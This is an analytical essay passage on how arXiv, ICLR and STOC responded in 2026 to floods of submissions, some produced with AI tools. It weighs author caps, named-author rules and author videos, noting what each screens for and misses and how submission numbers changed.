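Scientific publishing faced a version of this problem in 2026. arXiv is a server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't referee it. By September, submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 a month, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

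Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. The cap screens for authors who submit in bulk. Moderators can apply it without having to recognize bad papers, so making a bad paper look better doesn't help get it past the cap.

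For the same reason, the cap lets through a worthless paper from anyone who submits only one, and delays the third good paper from someone who has three. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the cap applies to the person submitting, not to every author, so large collaborations can take turns. Avasthi (2026) objects that the moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month, and adds that rejected papers count toward the limit. That is hard on an author whose good paper the moderators reject by mistake. But it also gives authors a reason to screen their own work, and they may know its weaknesses better than a moderator.

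Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to tell whether the cap worked.

ICLR, the machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they had never published at a major AI conference. The second limit uses an author's record in place of a judgment about the paper, so it excludes a newcomer's second paper however good it is.

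According to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding them. The organizers worried about the number and quality of papers, and about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. They adopted several rules for the 2027 conference, which they describe as experiments.

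| Rule | What it screens for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Authors who submit in bulk | Weak papers from people who submit only a few |
| Named human authors | People unwilling to stand behind the work | Authors with little reputation to lose |
| Public submissions | Unfinished drafts rushed in before the deadline | Finished papers of little interest |
| A 20-to-30-minute video by an author | Authors who can't explain the result | Errors in a proof that an author explains well |

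Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665.

The video requirement is the most interesting rule, because it helps reviewers assess the authors as well as the paper. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider whether competent physicists wrote it in good faith. A video gives reviewers this kind of evidence in fairly little time. Checking the proofs would take far longer than watching all 1,665 videos once, which at 25 minutes each would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven for each of the program committee's 99 members.

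Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. In effect, they can decline to judge the mathematics and reject by default. This rule suits a conference that wants good talks, and a wrong rejection does fairly little harm because the paper is still public. The rule would be a bad way to decide whether a theorem is true, because an AI may have found a correct proof that no listed author can explain, and a fluent author may believe a wrong one.

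Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), worries that judging authors' videos will hurt non-native English speakers and could worsen unconscious bias. He also thinks the five-paper limit might hurt students whose advisors are very active. But he expects the video to make things somewhat harder for people who generate papers from a few prompts, since a convincing AI-generated video of an author would cost too much for now. He says recent AI models are much better at checking proofs when prompted correctly, which could free the committee to judge how much a paper matters.

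STOC could estimate how many correct and important papers the video rule rejects by sending a random sample of papers with poor talks to full technical review. If there are many, reviewers should stop rejecting papers on the talk alone.
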